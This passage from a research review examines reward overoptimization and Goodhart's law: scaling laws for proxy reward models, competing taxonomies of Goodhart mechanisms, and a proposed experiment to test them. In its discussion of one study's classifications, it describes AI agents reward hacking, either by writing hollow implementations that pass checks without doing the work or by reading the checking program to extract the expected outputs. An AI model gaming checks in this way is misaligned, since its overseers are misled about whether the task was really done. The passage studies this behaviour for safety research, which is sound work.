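Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of the amount of data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of this law, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak gain by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, the law fit with an R² of 0.992, but a plain logarithm reached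 0.990, so the exact formula can't be determined from those data.

Their theory treats optimization as choosing among independent, normally distributed rewards using limited comparisons. It doesn't include missing features or neglected regions, but it still predicts a limit on how much optimization the data can support. If an overoptimization curve fits this theory well, that is therefore a reason not to infer an error type from the curve.

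Earlier results on model size, reviewed in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), are mixed. More capable agents often exploited faulty rewards more, as in the traffic experiments. But Gao and colleagues found little difference between two sizes of policy, and a later team found that a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion when trained directly on preferences.

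### Disagreements about the mechanisms

Researchers also use the names of the mechanisms differently, which makes it harder to test whether each error type leads to a particular mechanism. Mateusz, writing about work at the organization Convergence Analysis, classifies failures by which part of a causal diagram someone got wrong: the arrows (structure), the formulas that go with them (function) or the random parts (randomness). In this scheme, causal Goodhart is a mistake about structure, extremal Goodhart is a mistake about function, and adversarial Goodhart is a change in the environment between learning and acting.

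In this scheme, regressional Goodhart occurs when an action affects the measurement both directly and through the goal. Krakovna and Kumar draw nearly the same diagram for tampering, where some variable affects the reward without affecting the goal, but they classify tampering as causal Goodhart.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, apply the names of the four Goodhart mechanisms to exploits by AI agents in command-line tasks. They label hollow implementations, which pass the checks without doing the work, as extremal. They call any active exploitation of the gap between proxy and goal adversarial, including reading the checking program to extract the expected outputs. Gao and colleagues similarly use "adversarial" for a policy that manipulates the proxy. By Krakovna and Kumar's definition, extracting the outputs would be causal, since it raises the agent's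 score without affecting the goal, and adversarial only if the agent also had a different goal of its own.

Belenky and colleagues also define regressional Goodhart as a correlation that degrades under optimization, which is close to what Garrabrant calls extremal. They assign whole categories of exploits to mechanisms and leave labeling individual cases to future work. Counts of their labels are therefore weak evidence of how often each mechanism occurs.

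### An experiment that could settle the question

A convincing test would start in simulators where the researchers know the true reward. They could give many designers the same list of features and ask each to write a reward, so that the errors are ones people actually make. Other researchers, who haven't seen any training results, would then classify each error.

The comparison would need proxies with errors of similar size, for example proxies that correlate equally with the true reward under an ordinary policy. Otherwise, a difference between error types might only show that one group contained worse proxies. The team would then optimize each proxy at several strengths, both by selecting among existing runs and by training an agent that can change its environment.

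Each mechanism also needs a test that the researchers fix in advance:

- A failure is regressional if the chosen policy's true value is lower than its proxy value suggested, but still rises with the proxy.
- It is extremal if the decline disappears when the agent has to stay within the range of behavior in the original data.
- It is causal if selecting runs with a high proxy value improves the goal and raising the proxy directly doesn't.
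- It is adversarial if it disappears when the other agents can't adapt to the proxy.

Some failures, like the diverted traffic, would pass more than one test, and the researchers should record every label that applies instead of choosing one.

Researchers could then check whether knowing the error type improves predictions of the mechanism once they know the error's size and tail, its relation to the goal, and the optimization method. They would need about 100 proxies of each type to detect a difference between a 40% and a 60% rate of extremal failures at conventional statistical standards. Repeating the classification with a second list of features would show how many errors change type. Any tendency that appeared with both lists would be more useful to a designer who has to choose their own list.
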